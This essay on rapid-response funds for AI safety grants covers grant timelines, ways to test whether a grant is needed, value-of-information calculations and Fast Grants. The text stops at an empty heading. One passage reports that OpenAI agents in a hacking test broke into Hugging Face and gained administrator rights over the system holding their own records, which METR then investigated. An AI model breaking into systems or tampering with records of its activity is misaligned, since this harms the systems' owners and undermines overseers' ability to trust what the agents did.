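# Rapid-response funds for AI safety: judging within days whether a grant is needed

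## What a rapid-response fund is, and why some AI safety work has a deadline

A rapid-response fund is money that a donor or foundation sets aside in advance, with a decision process meant to take days or a few weeks. Most grants come from ordinary application rounds, which usually last months. Scientists drew on rapid-response funds during the Covid-19 pandemic, and relief agencies keep them for floods and droughts. A few funders now run them for AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm.

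A rapid-response fund is useful because some projects are time-critical, meaning that they lose much of their value if they must wait for an ordinary grant round. For example, a comment on a draft regulation is worth little after the consultation closes. But applicants have a strong incentive to call their projects urgent, and checking whether a deadline is real takes time. A funder therefore needs to know which checks it can complete in a few days and what it risks by skipping the rest.

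### How a grant gets from application to payment

Funders differ in their forms and titles, but most grants pass through a queue, an investigation, a sign-off, legal checks and a bank transfer.

Applications can be delayed for reasons unrelated to the project. In 2025 EA Funds, a group of charitable funds that supports AI safety among other causes, paused its grantmaking during a merger. According to the rule quoted in a discussion under the notice *EA Funds grantmaking pause runs 1 June*, staff would not process requests submitted after 9 May until at least 1 August. Someone who applied on 10 May faced almost twelve weeks before processing started. One reader had thought "processing" meant only the final checks and the payout, and had expected evaluation to continue.

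Once a staff member picks up the application, they question the applicant about the plan and budget, and talk to the applicant's former colleagues and outside experts. At Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, this investigation typically takes one to three months, according to the funder's *Grantmaking Process*. It needs about 20 hours of the applicant's time, so the applicant spends most of those weeks waiting.

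The investigator usually cannot commit the money alone. A written recommendation goes to senior staff, and at an older foundation such as the MacArthur Foundation, some proposals also need board approval. A rapid-response fund can shorten this stage by naming a delegated approver, one person who may commit the fund's money without committee approval.

Legal checks depend on who the recipient is. For an established US charity, the funder typically only checks the tax authority's database, as Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* explains. For a foreign nonprofit, the funder must either establish that the organisation is equivalent to a US public charity or take on a legal duty to follow how it spends the money. Either route commonly takes 45 to 90 days, and the funder also checks key staff against sanctions lists. If someone has already obtained a certificate of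 equivalence, the funder can buy it and finish far sooner. These legal checks are part of due diligence, the checks a funder makes before paying, which also cover the applicant, the plan, possible harm and conflicts of interest.

The transfer comes next, and it often has to wait for a batch of payments. ImpactAssets' *How long does it take to fulfill my grant request?* describes weekly payments to organisations already approved, while payments to unverified ones can take two weeks or more. An older forum post, *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds*, mentions monthly transfers, with earlier payment on request.

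Decision time is the number of days from a complete application to a yes or no, and payment time is the number of days from a yes to money in the grantee's account. The published schedules of three large funders show that a funder can be quick at one and slow at the other. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) publishes a chart of its standard process. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI models, opened a research fund in March 2025. *The Alignment Project*, also from the institute, describes a larger round it ran later.

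| Funder | Time to a decision | After the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 1–3 months of investigation, then 1–2 weeks for approval | Median in 2024: 22 days for individuals and US nonprofits, 40 for foreign nonprofits, 76 for foreign universities |
| NSF | About 6 months, after 90 days to prepare a proposal | About 30 days to process the award |
| AI Security Institute, fund of March 2025 | 2–4 weeks for shortlisting, typically 2 for the full application, up to 4 for the decision | Monthly, in arrears |
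| AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | First deadline 10 September 2025, decisions due 5–19 November | Project starts within 2 weeks of a signed agreement |

The Alignment Project's decision time depends on which deadline it is counted from. Shortlisted applicants were asked to spend four weeks improving a full application, due on 15 October. The decision took three to five weeks from that date, but eight to ten from the first deadline, so a funder can look faster by counting from a later date. Payment in arrears is a separate problem, because the grantee must spend first and claim the money back. That may suit a university, but it doesn't help a team that cannot meet its next payroll, however quickly the institute decides.

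### What it means for a grant to be necessary

Necessity means that this fund must pay now, because nobody else will pay in time and waiting would destroy value. Either condition can hold without the other. For example, a team may face a payroll date while another donor is already preparing a transfer, and a project that no other funder will support may be just as useful if it starts in six months.

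Applicants who say nobody else will pay are predicting the counterfactual, which is what would happen to the project if this fund said no. Often the project would survive. The team might start two months later, drop one hire, borrow, or find another donor. If the gap closes without the fund's money, the claimed emergency was a false alarm, though not necessarily a dishonest one, since applicants often do not know what other donors are about to do.

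80,000 Hours' 2026 career guide, *Grantmaking for AI safety*, notes that another funder may eventually say yes, but only after the opportunity has closed or the founder has taken a job. It also notes that a project may still lack money because several funders looked at it and declined for good reasons. A fund that receives an urgent request should therefore ask directly who has already refused, and why.

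Besides approving or rejecting a grant, a fund can offer a guarantee or set a trigger. A funding guarantee is a promise to pay only if the expected source of money fails to, which suits a team whose main grant is late but probable. A trigger is a measurable condition, fixed in advance, that releases money when it is met. Setting one lets the fund make part of its judgement before the decision becomes urgent.

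### Four kinds of deadline

Laws and consultations have the most visible deadlines. An agency that asks for comments prints the closing date in its notice, and a legislature's calendar limits when anyone can still change a bill. In 2025 the US Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate struck from a budget bill on 1 July. A grant to oppose it that arrived in August would have been too late to affect that vote. 80,000 Hours counts the campaign against the moratorium among the field's most influential work and notes that it relied on philanthropic support. The campaign had a deadline, but this doesn't show that any particular grant had to be fast.

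An applicant can show that such a deadline is real by supplying the official notice or the bill's timetable and naming the person or committee who could still act on the work. The date alone is weak evidence, because agencies extend consultations and a proposal that fails in one bill may return in another, in which case late work keeps some of its value.

Researchers can get access to a model, or to evidence after an incident, with almost no warning. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed with OpenAI on 29 July to investigate the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the work on OpenAI's premises began at 6:30 that evening and had to finish by the night of 31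 July, which left no time for a grant process.

The investigators could start because they already had salaries and an employer. When the window is two days, a grant needs to have been made long before to be useful. The team consisted of two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit. METR took no payment from OpenAI, although it used roughly $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving.

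OpenAI also invited the team back on 5–6 August and again on 15–16 August, so a funder that had treated 31 July as the last useful day would have been wrong. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts, the records of what individual agents did and reasoned, and had about 1,300 by the last visit. Most of the published analysis rests on that larger set. A funder should ask for the company's written confirmation of the dates, the material on offer and the chance of an extension. Requests to fund such investigations may become more common. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's proposal that AI companies open their most serious incidents to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers.

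A third kind of deadline arises when a person or team is about to leave the field for lack of money. In 2026, Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI laboratory and wanted to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and Brewer thought a slower process would probably have meant no grant. This is a funder's account of its own success, and nobody can observe what the two would have done otherwise. But a funder can ask to see competing job offers, with their expiry dates, and ask whether the employers would wait.

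An existing team can show its deadline with a bank balance and a list of monthly costs. A group with $90,000 and costs of $30,000 a month can pay salaries for three months. The real deadline may be earlier, because staff start looking for work before the last payday and the employer may owe them notice. It may also be later, if the founders can defer their own pay or a confirmed grant is on its way. A funder should see the balance and any pending applications, because a team in any of these situations could say it is "running out of money".

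Data and equipment can disappear too, sometimes within days. By the time METR's team arrived, OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved in the break-in, so the investigators could not question it. Most of the transcripts were missing a small amount of the agents' activity, partly because the software environments had reset. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the type of system that stored it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had materially altered the record, but could not rule it out.

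Money would not have repaired any of this. An early request to preserve the records might have helped, and it takes the sender almost no effort. So the evidence for this kind of deadline should include a deletion notice, a retention policy or the end date of an equipment lease, along with the holder's answer to a request for more time. Where copying is cheap, a small grant can save the data now, and the analysis can wait for an ordinary funding round.

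### More money, and the same number of people to judge it

AI safety philanthropy is small but growing quickly. 80,000 Hours estimates that all giving to the field up to mid-2026 came to under $5 billion. It bases this on Coefficient Giving's total of over $6 billion for all causes, less than half of which went to AI safety, and on an earlier finding that Coefficient Giving supplied well over half of the field's money through 2024. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) puts Coefficient Giving's total at more than $8 billion, which would raise the upper limit, so the $5 billion figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

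Much larger sums may follow. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of giving. A company fund holds 5% of the shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, and has announced no timetable for spending them. Employees have pledged shares worth an estimated $23 billion, which the company will match with roughly $53 billion more, both figures at a price of $95 a share. The seven founders have pledged 80% of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but can revoke those pledges.

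Little of this money can reach grantees soon. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders' restrictions can last up to 365 days. Some of the shares will go into donor-advised funds, which let donors recommend grants whenever they choose and have no annual payout requirement. The donors may also prefer other causes, such as global health or animal welfare. Stan reported that Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. If one-eighth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $5 billion a year, which matches the upper end of 80,000 Hours' estimate of all the funding it has ever received.

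Even so, how long applications wait depends on the people who read them. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) guessed that 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Hazell called this a low-confidence estimate from 20 minutes' work, but had also seen plausible proposals at Coefficient Giving sit in the queue or be rejected because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. Hazell and 80,000 Hours both write to recruit grantmakers, so their claims call for some caution, although the arithmetic supports them.

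When a queue is steady, the average wait equals the number of applications in it divided by the number staff finish each month. If a small team finishes six applications a month and has 24 in its queue, the average wait is four months. Doubling the team's budget doesn't change either number by itself, but if news of the increase attracts another 24 applicants, the wait for someone joining the back of the queue rises to eight months.

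The Long-Term Future Fund, a part of EA Funds that supports AI safety, made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, a manager of the fund wrote that it had failed to stay fast and reliable as it grew, and could not dependably meet applicants' deadlines. The median response time from January 2022 to April 2023 was 29 days. The average over the fund's whole history was 54 days, raised by a few very long waits.

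Funders can decide faster by hiring evaluators, but 80,000 Hours finds that few people have the necessary experience and that there is no established way to train them. Funders can also investigate less and accept more mistakes. In either case, legal checks on a new or foreign organisation take weeks unless someone has done them beforehand.

New donors also make it harder to judge whether a grant is needed. At present, a fund manager can ask a handful of large funders whether they intend to support a project. But about half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in its giving programme, and any of them might fund the same project. A fund manager can't ask them all in the few days available.

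## When another day of checking is worth the delay

A fund manager who cannot ask every donor must still decide how long to keep asking. With another day, the manager may learn that someone else will pay or that the plan has a serious flaw, but a time-critical project may lose value in the meantime. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, explained how to weigh such choices in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*. Information has value for a decision only if it could change what the decision-maker does. Its value is how much better they can expect to do with it than without it, and a check is worth making if this expected gain outweighs the expense, effort and any loss from delay.

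Regulators face the same choice with new drugs. *Putting the substance in substantial evidence* gives an example in which two more years of research would save patients 435.5 years of good health by making the decision less uncertain. Patients would lose 127.4 years while waiting, so the research is worth doing, with a net gain of 308.1 years. A fund can make the same comparison in dollars and days.

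### What the gain from paying now depends on

Let V be the project's value if done on time, p its chance of success, a the chance that nobody else pays in time, and l the share of value lost by waiting for the ordinary round. Then, roughly:

gain from paying now instead of waiting = a × l × p × V − harm done by checking less

The fund can set V in dollars by comparison with its other grants. If V is $240,000, certain success would do as much good as $240,000 of the fund's usual grants. The formula leaves out the grant's cost because the fund would pay the same amount in the ordinary round. But if the project cannot survive the wait, l is 1 and the alternative is to pay nothing, so the formula must also subtract the cost.

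The four factors multiply, so halving any one halves the gain. Suppose V is $240,000, p is 0.5 and a is 0.6. If waiting would lose a fifth of the value, paying now gains $14,400, before counting any harm. If waiting would lose all of it, paying now gains $72,000, before subtracting the grant.

An application describes a problem and a plan, so reviewers naturally spend their time on V and p. The other two factors are harder to judge from the application, because a depends on what other donors intend and l depends on what would happen if the fund waited.

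Even careful funders make only rough estimates of whether a grant is needed. GiveWell is an American organisation that directs donations to global health programmes. Its *The fungibility question* gives a 20% chance that one of two large malaria funders would have stepped in to pay for a programme of preventive medicine in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and a 65% chance in Togo. That leaves about an 80% chance that the grant was needed in Sokoto and a 35% chance in Togo. Partly for this reason, GiveWell rated the programme about 30 times as cost-effective as giving people cash in Sokoto, but only 11 times in Togo. When a reader asked where the percentages came from, a staff member called them "necessarily subjective guesses". For two other programmes, GiveWell's *Center for Global Development* (2024) records that staff had spent "considerably less time" on such estimates than on the main analysis.

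GiveWell's *Would other organizations have funded AMF's bednet distributions if AMF hadn't?* looks back at five distributions of mosquito nets that the Against Malaria Foundation considered in 2012 and 2013 but did not fund. Another funder committed money to one of them soon afterwards. Two went ahead six to nine months later than the foundation would have managed, and two after delays of 18 and about 36 months. How often nobody else paid in time therefore depends on the deadline. If the nets had to come within three months, it happened in four of the five cases, but allowing a year reduces that to two. The sample is small, and GiveWell noted that whatever put the foundation off may have put other funders off too.

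Some of the clearest evidence on l comes from American biomedical labs. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) looks at labs whose main government grants were all eventually renewed, and compares those whose money arrived more than 30 days late with those that had no gap. In labs with a single such grant, a gap made staff 3 percentage points, or about 40%, more likely to be no longer working in the United States. In labs with several grants, it had no measurable effect. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones.

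These are university labs, and a small AI safety nonprofit may lose people faster or slower. But two teams with the same payroll date can have very different values of l, depending on what other money they hold. The damage may also come in the first few weeks, in which case a fund that takes two months would prevent little more of it than a six-month round.

### A request for $60,000

Suppose a group asks for $60,000, with V, p and a as above. Its project loses a tenth of V each day until nothing is left on day ten, so an ordinary round would be far too late. If the fund pays at once, it spends $60,000 whatever happens. In six cases out of ten its money makes the project possible, and the project is then worth $120,000 on average, since it has an even chance of success:

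0.6 × 120,000 − 60,000 = $12,000

The fund could instead make a three-day check, costing $2,000, which reveals for certain whether another funder will pay. By then the project's expected value has fallen to $84,000, but the fund pays only if nobody else will:

0.6 × (84,000 − 60,000) − 2,000 = $12,400

The check saves $60,000 in the four cases out of ten where another funder would pay, or $24,000 on average. Each day of delay costs $7,200, so three days cost $21,600. The check itself costs another $2,000, which leaves the fund $400 better off than if it had paid at once, so the break-even point is about three days.

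| What the fund does | Value falls by a tenth each day | Value holds until day ten |
|---|---|---|
| Pays at once | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Checks for one day | $26,800 | $34,000 |
| Checks for three days | $12,400 | $34,000 |
| Checks for five days | −$2,000 | $34,000 |
| Refuses at once | $0 | $0 |

After five days of decay, the project's expected value is only $60,000, the price of the grant. Paying for it then gains the fund nothing, and the fund has lost the cost of the check. The same check would be worth far more if the project's value didn't decay, because the fund would lose nothing by waiting.

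Delay is even worse when it produces no information. If the request sits unread for two days and the fund then pays without checking, the result is 0.6 × 96,000 − 60,000, a loss of $2,400. The grant was worth making when the request arrived, and the delay alone made it no longer worth making.

The best choice also depends on the starting value of a. With these numbers, a three-day check is best when a is between about 8% and 60%. Outside that range, the check is too unlikely to change the decision, so the fund should pay at once if a is higher and refuse at once if it is lower. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes a similar rule for adopting a new technology, in which the decision-maker adopts above an upper threshold, rejects below a lower one, and gathers information only in between.

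Few real checks give certainty. In March 2025 GiveWell paid a forecasting company $72,000 for predictions of US aid spending, but still put little weight on any single number (GiveWell 2025). A quick check that is sometimes wrong can still be better than a slow one that is always right. Suppose a day of phone calls, also costing $2,000, gives the right answer about the other funder 80% of the time. Acting on that answer is worth $16,240, more than the certain answer is worth on day three. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* similarly finds that timeliness strongly affects the value of tests for toxic chemicals, so a faster test can be better even if it reduces uncertainty by less.

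A fund can also decide day by day whether to keep checking. *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty* (Horvitz and Rutledge, 2013; first presented in 1991) describes Protos, an experimental program for emergency medicine. Before each further step, Protos compared the expected benefit of more analysis with the harm from delaying treatment, and it stopped when the benefit no longer exceeded the harm. In one breathing emergency, it stopped after 20 seconds. When the researchers made delay less harmful, it ran for 40 seconds.

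The program looked only one step ahead, which can mislead. A fund waiting three days for another donor's reply learns nothing on the first day, so under this rule it would stop waiting immediately. The fund should compare the full three-day delay with the benefit of getting the reply, and reconsider if the reply is late.

### When the displaced money does some good

The example simplifies by treating the fund's $60,000 as wasted whenever another funder would have paid. The other funder keeps its own $60,000 and can spend it elsewhere. GiveWell, for instance, assigns some value to displaced money. By its figures, a displaced dollar from the Global Fund, a large international health funder, does a little under half as much good as GiveWell normally requires from a dollar of its own grants.

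If the money displaced from another funder does half as much good as the fund's own, paying at once is worth $24,000 rather than $12,000. The three-day check is still worth $12,400, because a fund that knows who will pay doesn't displace anyone. The longest worthwhile check falls from three days to less than a day and a half. If the other funder would use the money just as well, paying at once is worth $36,000 and there is no reason to investigate.

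That last case may be close to the truth where a few careful funders dominate. *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual* argues that such funders would probably have spent the money on something else of high value. Coefficient Giving is in roughly this position in AI safety. Displacing a new donor's gift would waste much more if the donor would otherwise leave the money in a donor-advised fund for years.

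A grant can also draw in other people's money, and the fund should then subtract the good that money would otherwise have done. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) describes a hypothetical charity that spends $5,000 and causes a government to spend another $5,000 on the same programme, which saves 1,000 lives. The government's money would otherwise have saved 250, so GiveWell credits the charity with 750 lives, at about $6.66 each.

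### Steady decay and hard deadlines

The right-hand column of the table describes a project with a hard deadline, whose value stays the same until day ten and then disappears. In *Time-Critical Action*, a 1997 paper on emergency care, Horvitz and Seiver (2013) distinguish this case from steady decay, which they call "urgency", and from a deadline whose date nobody knows in advance.

When a grant has a hard deadline, waiting has no downside before that date except the staff time it takes, so the fund should use the days it has. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) makes this point mathematically for statistical tests. When the reward depends only on reaching a correct finding by a fixed date, the best test generally uses the evidence up to that date. It can end early only if later observations could not change the result.

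A fund must decide early enough to leave time for payment and for the work itself. If a consultation closes on day ten, payment takes three days, and the group needs four days to write its comment, the fund must decide by day three. If it treats the closing date as its own deadline, it will pay for work that nobody has time to do. But a fund that assumes every grant loses value steadily with each day of delay will rush decisions that could safely have waited.

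Checking can be worth more when a project might disappear during the delay than when it steadily loses value, even if the average loss is the same. Suppose the project in the example has a 30% chance of disappearing during the three-day check and otherwise keeps its full value. If the fund can see whether the project still exists before paying, the check is worth $23,200. If the project instead steadily loses 30% of its value, the check is worth $12,400, because the fund still pays full price.

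*Grab It Before It's Gone* (Campbell, Gaitsgori and colleagues, 2025) treats this problem mathematically as one of hiring. A company watches a candidate's interview and must make an offer before a rival does. It should make the offer once it is confident enough, and the confidence it needs can change over time. It never gains by rejecting the candidate early, because the model puts no penalty on watching longer. A fund has more reason to refuse quickly, because checking takes staff time and an early refusal lets the applicant look elsewhere.

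Campbell and colleagues also assume that strong candidates tend to become unavailable sooner than weak ones. The same may be true of projects, since other funders are more likely to pick up the strong ones. If so, the projects that still need the fund's money are weaker than average, and the fund should base its estimate of the chance of success on those projects alone.

The decision can reverse if projects that other funders would back are also more likely to succeed. Suppose the project has a 70% chance of success if another funder would have backed it, and about 37% if nobody would. The average is still 50%, but paying at once now loses $7,200, because the fund's money makes a difference only when nobody else would back the project, which is when its chance of success is lower.

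### Why possible harm can justify missing a deadline

Some projects could do damage far larger than the grant. A team might publish a method for removing a model's safeguards, for example, or lobby so clumsily that legislators stop listening to more careful groups. Let H be the size of the possible harm and h its probability. The fund's money causes the harm only if nobody else would have paid, so the expected harm from the grant is a × h × H, where a is the probability that nobody else would have paid.

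If the $60,000 request also carried a 5% chance of causing $1 million of harm, the expected harm would be 0.6 × 0.05 × $1,000,000, or $30,000, and paying at once would go from a gain of $12,000 to a loss of $18,000. A four-day check that could settle both whether another funder will pay and whether the project is dangerous would be worth $4,840, making it better than either paying at once or refusing. Without the possible harm, a four-day check would be worth less than half as much as paying at once.

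Sometimes no adequate check can finish before the deadline, and the fund has to choose between approving the grant unchecked and missing the opportunity. Here it should let the deadline pass if it thinks the chance of harm is above 2%, because the expected harm then exceeds the $12,000 it would gain. The harm may continue for years, even though the deadline limits how long the project can do good. Health agencies sometimes reason similarly. According to *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, withholding approval until more data arrive may be appropriate when the costs cannot be recovered, and may be the only option when the decision is hard to reverse, even though some patients lose out during the wait.

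Other funders' refusals also matter. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when several well-meaning people can each launch an initiative alone, it goes ahead more often than it should, because the person who acts tends to be the one who has most overestimated its value. If each of five funders has an independent 10% chance of missing a serious danger, there is a 41% chance that at least one will fund the grant.

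If nobody else will pay, a is higher, but h may be higher too. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone in such situations. A fund should find out whether any other donor refused because of the danger, though it need not give every donor a veto.

### When a small first payment beats both yes and no

A fund can often avoid the choice between paying everything and waiting. Suppose that in the original example, without the possible harm, $6,000 would keep the group working and preserve the project's full value during the three-day check. The fund pays the remaining $54,000 only if nobody else will support the project. If another funder does, the $6,000 is lost. The result is:

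0.6 × (120,000 − 60,000) − 0.4 × 6,000 − 2,000 = $31,600

That is more than twice what the fund gets by paying at once or by waiting for the check, and it has bought three days for a small part of the grant. If the payment does not protect the project and value keeps falling by a tenth a day, the result is $10,000, which is worse than either alternative. The fund should therefore ask what the first payment would preserve, such as a lease, a set of data or a researcher's acceptance of a job.

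Horvitz and Seiver describe a similar choice for ambulance crews, who can treat a patient at the scene or drive straight to hospital. Treatment at the scene delays arrival but slows the patient's decline, so it helps if it gains more time than it takes. For a fund, administration takes most of the time. Legal checks on a new foreign organisation can take weeks whether the payment is $6,000 or $60,000, so a small first payment to such a group may arrive no sooner than the full grant.

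GiveWell used part payments in 2025, when a freeze on US aid threatened malaria campaigns in six African countries. According to GiveWell's *Short-Term SMC Campaign Gaps*, it recommended about $3.2 million for preparations such as training and keeping key staff, without committing to the full campaigns. US funding returned in time for five of the six countries. For the sixth, Cameroon, GiveWell's *Jhpiego* describes monthly payments that had reached $1.8 million of a $3.6 million budget when US funding resumed. The part payments cost far less than funding all six campaigns at the start would have, and they reduced the risk of late or cancelled campaigns.

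Part payment works less well when uncertainty about funding drives people away. Tham and colleagues interviewed a lab leader whose technician, worried about funding, had already taken another job by the time the grant arrived. Two weeks' salary might not have kept the technician. If the fund is waiting for one known donor, a funding guarantee may reassure staff more, because it covers the whole sum. When a project's first step could cause harm, such as releasing a dangerous dataset, the fund should finish its safety check before it pays anything.

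## Emergency science money: Fast Grants and the public urgency schemes

In the spring of 2020, thousands of scientists wanted money to study a new virus, and most could truthfully claim that delay might lead to deaths. Claims of urgency therefore gave funders little help in choosing among them. Funders needed to know whose work would stop, or start too late, without their money. Fast Grants, a new private programme, tried to choose within two days. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) already had a fast procedure for research with a "severe urgency", and its staff had been making small grants without outside referees since 1990.

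### How Fast Grants decided in 48 hours

Fast Grants began with a five-minute call in March 2020 between Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Quick Grants From Tech Billionaires Aim to Speed Up Science Research* (2023). Patrick Hsu, a bioengineer at the University of California, Berkeley, was the third founder. They worried that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's funder of medical research, was moving too slowly. Some leading scientists were still waiting to hear whether they could use their existing grants for Covid-19 research.

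The founders opened applications on 7 April, about ten days after having the idea. They designed a form that would take a scientist less than half an hour. In *Fast Grants against Covid-19, an extension of Emergent Ventures*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen announced grants of $10,000 to $500,000, with a decision in under 48 hours.

Fast Grants' *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science* lists three conditions for applicants: they had to lead research at an academic institution, already be working on a project that could help with the pandemic within six months, and need more money to complete it. The last condition tested necessity only weakly, because the published rules did not require applicants to say who else they had asked for money or when they expected an answer.

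The founders expected a few hundred applications at most and received about 4,000 in the first week. Their 2021 essay for the venture capital firm a16z, *What we learned doing Fast Grants*, describes how they coped. Twenty reviewers, mostly early-career scientists from leading universities and laboratories, read the applications. At least three of them reviewed each funded application, but they did not have to agree, because the founders were looking for projects that one or two reviewers thought very much worth funding. By comparison, a successful NIH application is typically seen by 10 to 20 scientists and officials.

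Each reviewer spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours reviewing over the life of the programme, which received more than 6,000 applications. Across all reviewers, that comes to four to eight minutes per application. An expert can often tell in a few minutes whether a plan in their own field is sensible, but nobody can find out that quickly whether another funder is about to pay.

Fast Grants saved time on administration too. It ran under the Mercatus Center, a registered charity at George Mason University that already had a quick grant programme for other subjects. Most recipients worked at established universities, so the fund rarely had to vet a new organisation. Recipients could spend the money on any Covid-19 research. In return they sent monthly updates as short as one paragraph and posted their papers publicly when they submitted them to a journal.

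The first round committed about $21 million in 127 awards, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*, so roughly 3% of the first 4,000 applicants got a grant. The full dates are public for one of these grants. Borthwick (2022), in *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results*, reports that Jonathan Maguire, a professor of paediatrics in Toronto, applied on 6 April, was approved on 16 April and had the money on 20 April. The decision took ten days, not two, and payment took another four. That is still much faster than an R01, one of the NIH's main research grants, for which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) puts the wait at around 8 to 20 months.

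When the founders opened a second call on 12 July, they allowed themselves 14 days to decide on applications. Many of the obvious projects had started by then, so a few days' delay was likely to do less harm than in April. Scientists also knew more about the virus, so reviewers had more to check a proposal against. The founders could still approve a grant immediately if it could not wait.

The programme's founders raised money as they went, eventually more than $50 million for over 260 grants, and they stopped taking applications between the two calls. A scientist who missed the first call had to wait until July to apply. FAS argues that private citizens cannot keep raising money like this indefinitely. A standing rapid-response fund avoids having to raise money during an emergency, although it too will have to close if it spends all its money early.

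### What recipients can know about necessity

In 2021 the founders asked their grantees how much the money had sped up their work. Of those who replied, 32% said by "a few months", and 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant. The founders' essay gives neither the number of replies nor the response rate. *Reason* gives the second figure as 67%, citing a report in *Nature* that August.

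Taken literally, these answers imply about a two-in-three chance that nobody else would have paid, which is probably too high. Grantees may have overstated their need out of gratitude or in the hope of another grant. More importantly, they were guessing about other funders' decisions, since they knew which of their applications were pending but not which would have succeeded. The founders concede that most recipients might well have found the money eventually.

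For a time-critical project, though, "eventually" may be too late, so whether the grant was needed depends on the deadline, as with GiveWell's mosquito nets. Suppose 64 of 100 grantees say their work would not have happened without the grant, and half of the 64 are wrong because another funder would have paid them after five months. If the results are useful only within six months, nearly all 64 still needed the grant. If they would be just as useful a year later, only 32 did.

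While reviewing applications, Cowen and colleagues asked a number of applicants when other money might come. According to Inside Philanthropy, many expected it in six months, or four with luck. This was an informal poll, and applicants in the middle of a review have an obvious reason to be pessimistic about other funders. But the question is better than the one in the survey, because if an applicant names a funder and a date, the fund can check the answer with a phone call and later compare it with what happened.

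The survey covered only people who got the money, which is its largest gap. More than 5,700 applications failed, and the founders had software that recorded reviewers' scores. They could have asked applicants who narrowly missed a grant whether they did the work anyway, when they started and who paid. The grantees' answers would look exaggerated if most of these applicants had started within three months, and the 64% would be much more convincing if hardly any had. The near-misses were presumably a little weaker than the grantees and might have struggled more to raise money elsewhere, but close scores would keep that difference small.

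Without such a comparison, the best support for the founders comes from outside the survey. Berkeley's press office reported in May 2020 that the NIH had not granted any of the university's many proposals since the pandemic began. In *Bridging the COVID-19 funding gap*, from Washington University in St. Louis, a researcher there named Whelan recalls learning of a first Covid-19 grant from the NIH more than a year into the pandemic.

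Yet Whelan had equipped a high-containment laboratory by the end of January 2020, using departmental resources and money from the university's recruitment package. Slow federal funding therefore did not always stop the work. A fund can ask a university scientist how much unrestricted money they hold and whether their department will advance more, and usually get an answer the same day.

Sometimes a scientist has plenty of money but cannot use it for a new project. John Bell, a cancer researcher in Ottawa, told Borthwick that his team's cancer grants could not pay for its work on a Covid-19 vaccine. Such a restriction is stronger evidence than a general claim of need, because a fund can check the terms of the existing grants. Bell and Maguire both later won public grants in Canada. They might have won them anyway, or their early results might have helped. Borthwick reports that data from Bell's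 first grant led to his second.

The founders of Fast Grants funded a number of drug trials in the United States and were disappointed that very few took place, mainly because university ethics boards and similar bodies were slow to approve them. If a board takes three months and the team can apply to it straight away, money that arrives after two months may be as useful as money that arrives after two days. Applicants should therefore have to list everything besides funding that must be in place before the work can begin.

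The largest Fast Grant went to a trial that did start quickly. Edward Mills of McMaster University in Canada co-led the TOGETHER trial, which recruited patients in Brazil and found that fluvoxamine, a common antidepressant, cut hospital admissions for Covid-19 by up to 30%. Mills said that no traditional source would have funded the trial, and he gave the grant's speed part of the credit. Nobody can confirm the first claim, but the second is consistent with the team being ready to recruit when the money came.

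### A saliva test and the university that did not pay in time

The founders' favourite example is SalivaDirect, a test from Yale University. Early in the pandemic, most Covid-19 testing relied on swabs from the back of the nose, and swabs and staff trained to take them were scarce. The Yale team showed that saliva could work just as well. The US drug regulator gave the test emergency approval in August 2020, about four months after Fast Grants opened.

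According to the founders, the team could not get timely money from Yale's own School of Public Health, although the university has an endowment of more than $30 billion. This is better evidence that the grant was needed than a survey answer would be, because it identifies the most likely alternative funder and what it did. A grantmaker would still want to know whether the school had refused or just not replied, and whether the team had tried anyone else. The size of the endowment mattered less than how much the school could spend in April 2020 and who could authorize it.

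Even if the Yale project would have stalled without its grant, another group might have reached the same finding. Fast Grants also funded a team in Toronto, led by Steven Friedman, that was comparing saliva with nasal swabs. The value of the Yale grant is then the benefit of having the saliva test earlier, which could still be large during a swab shortage but is less than the full value of saliva testing. The founders judge the whole programme in a similar way. Their best guess is that some quite important work happened perhaps six months sooner, and they say Fast Grants did not change the timeline for vaccines.

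### Thin review and leading universities

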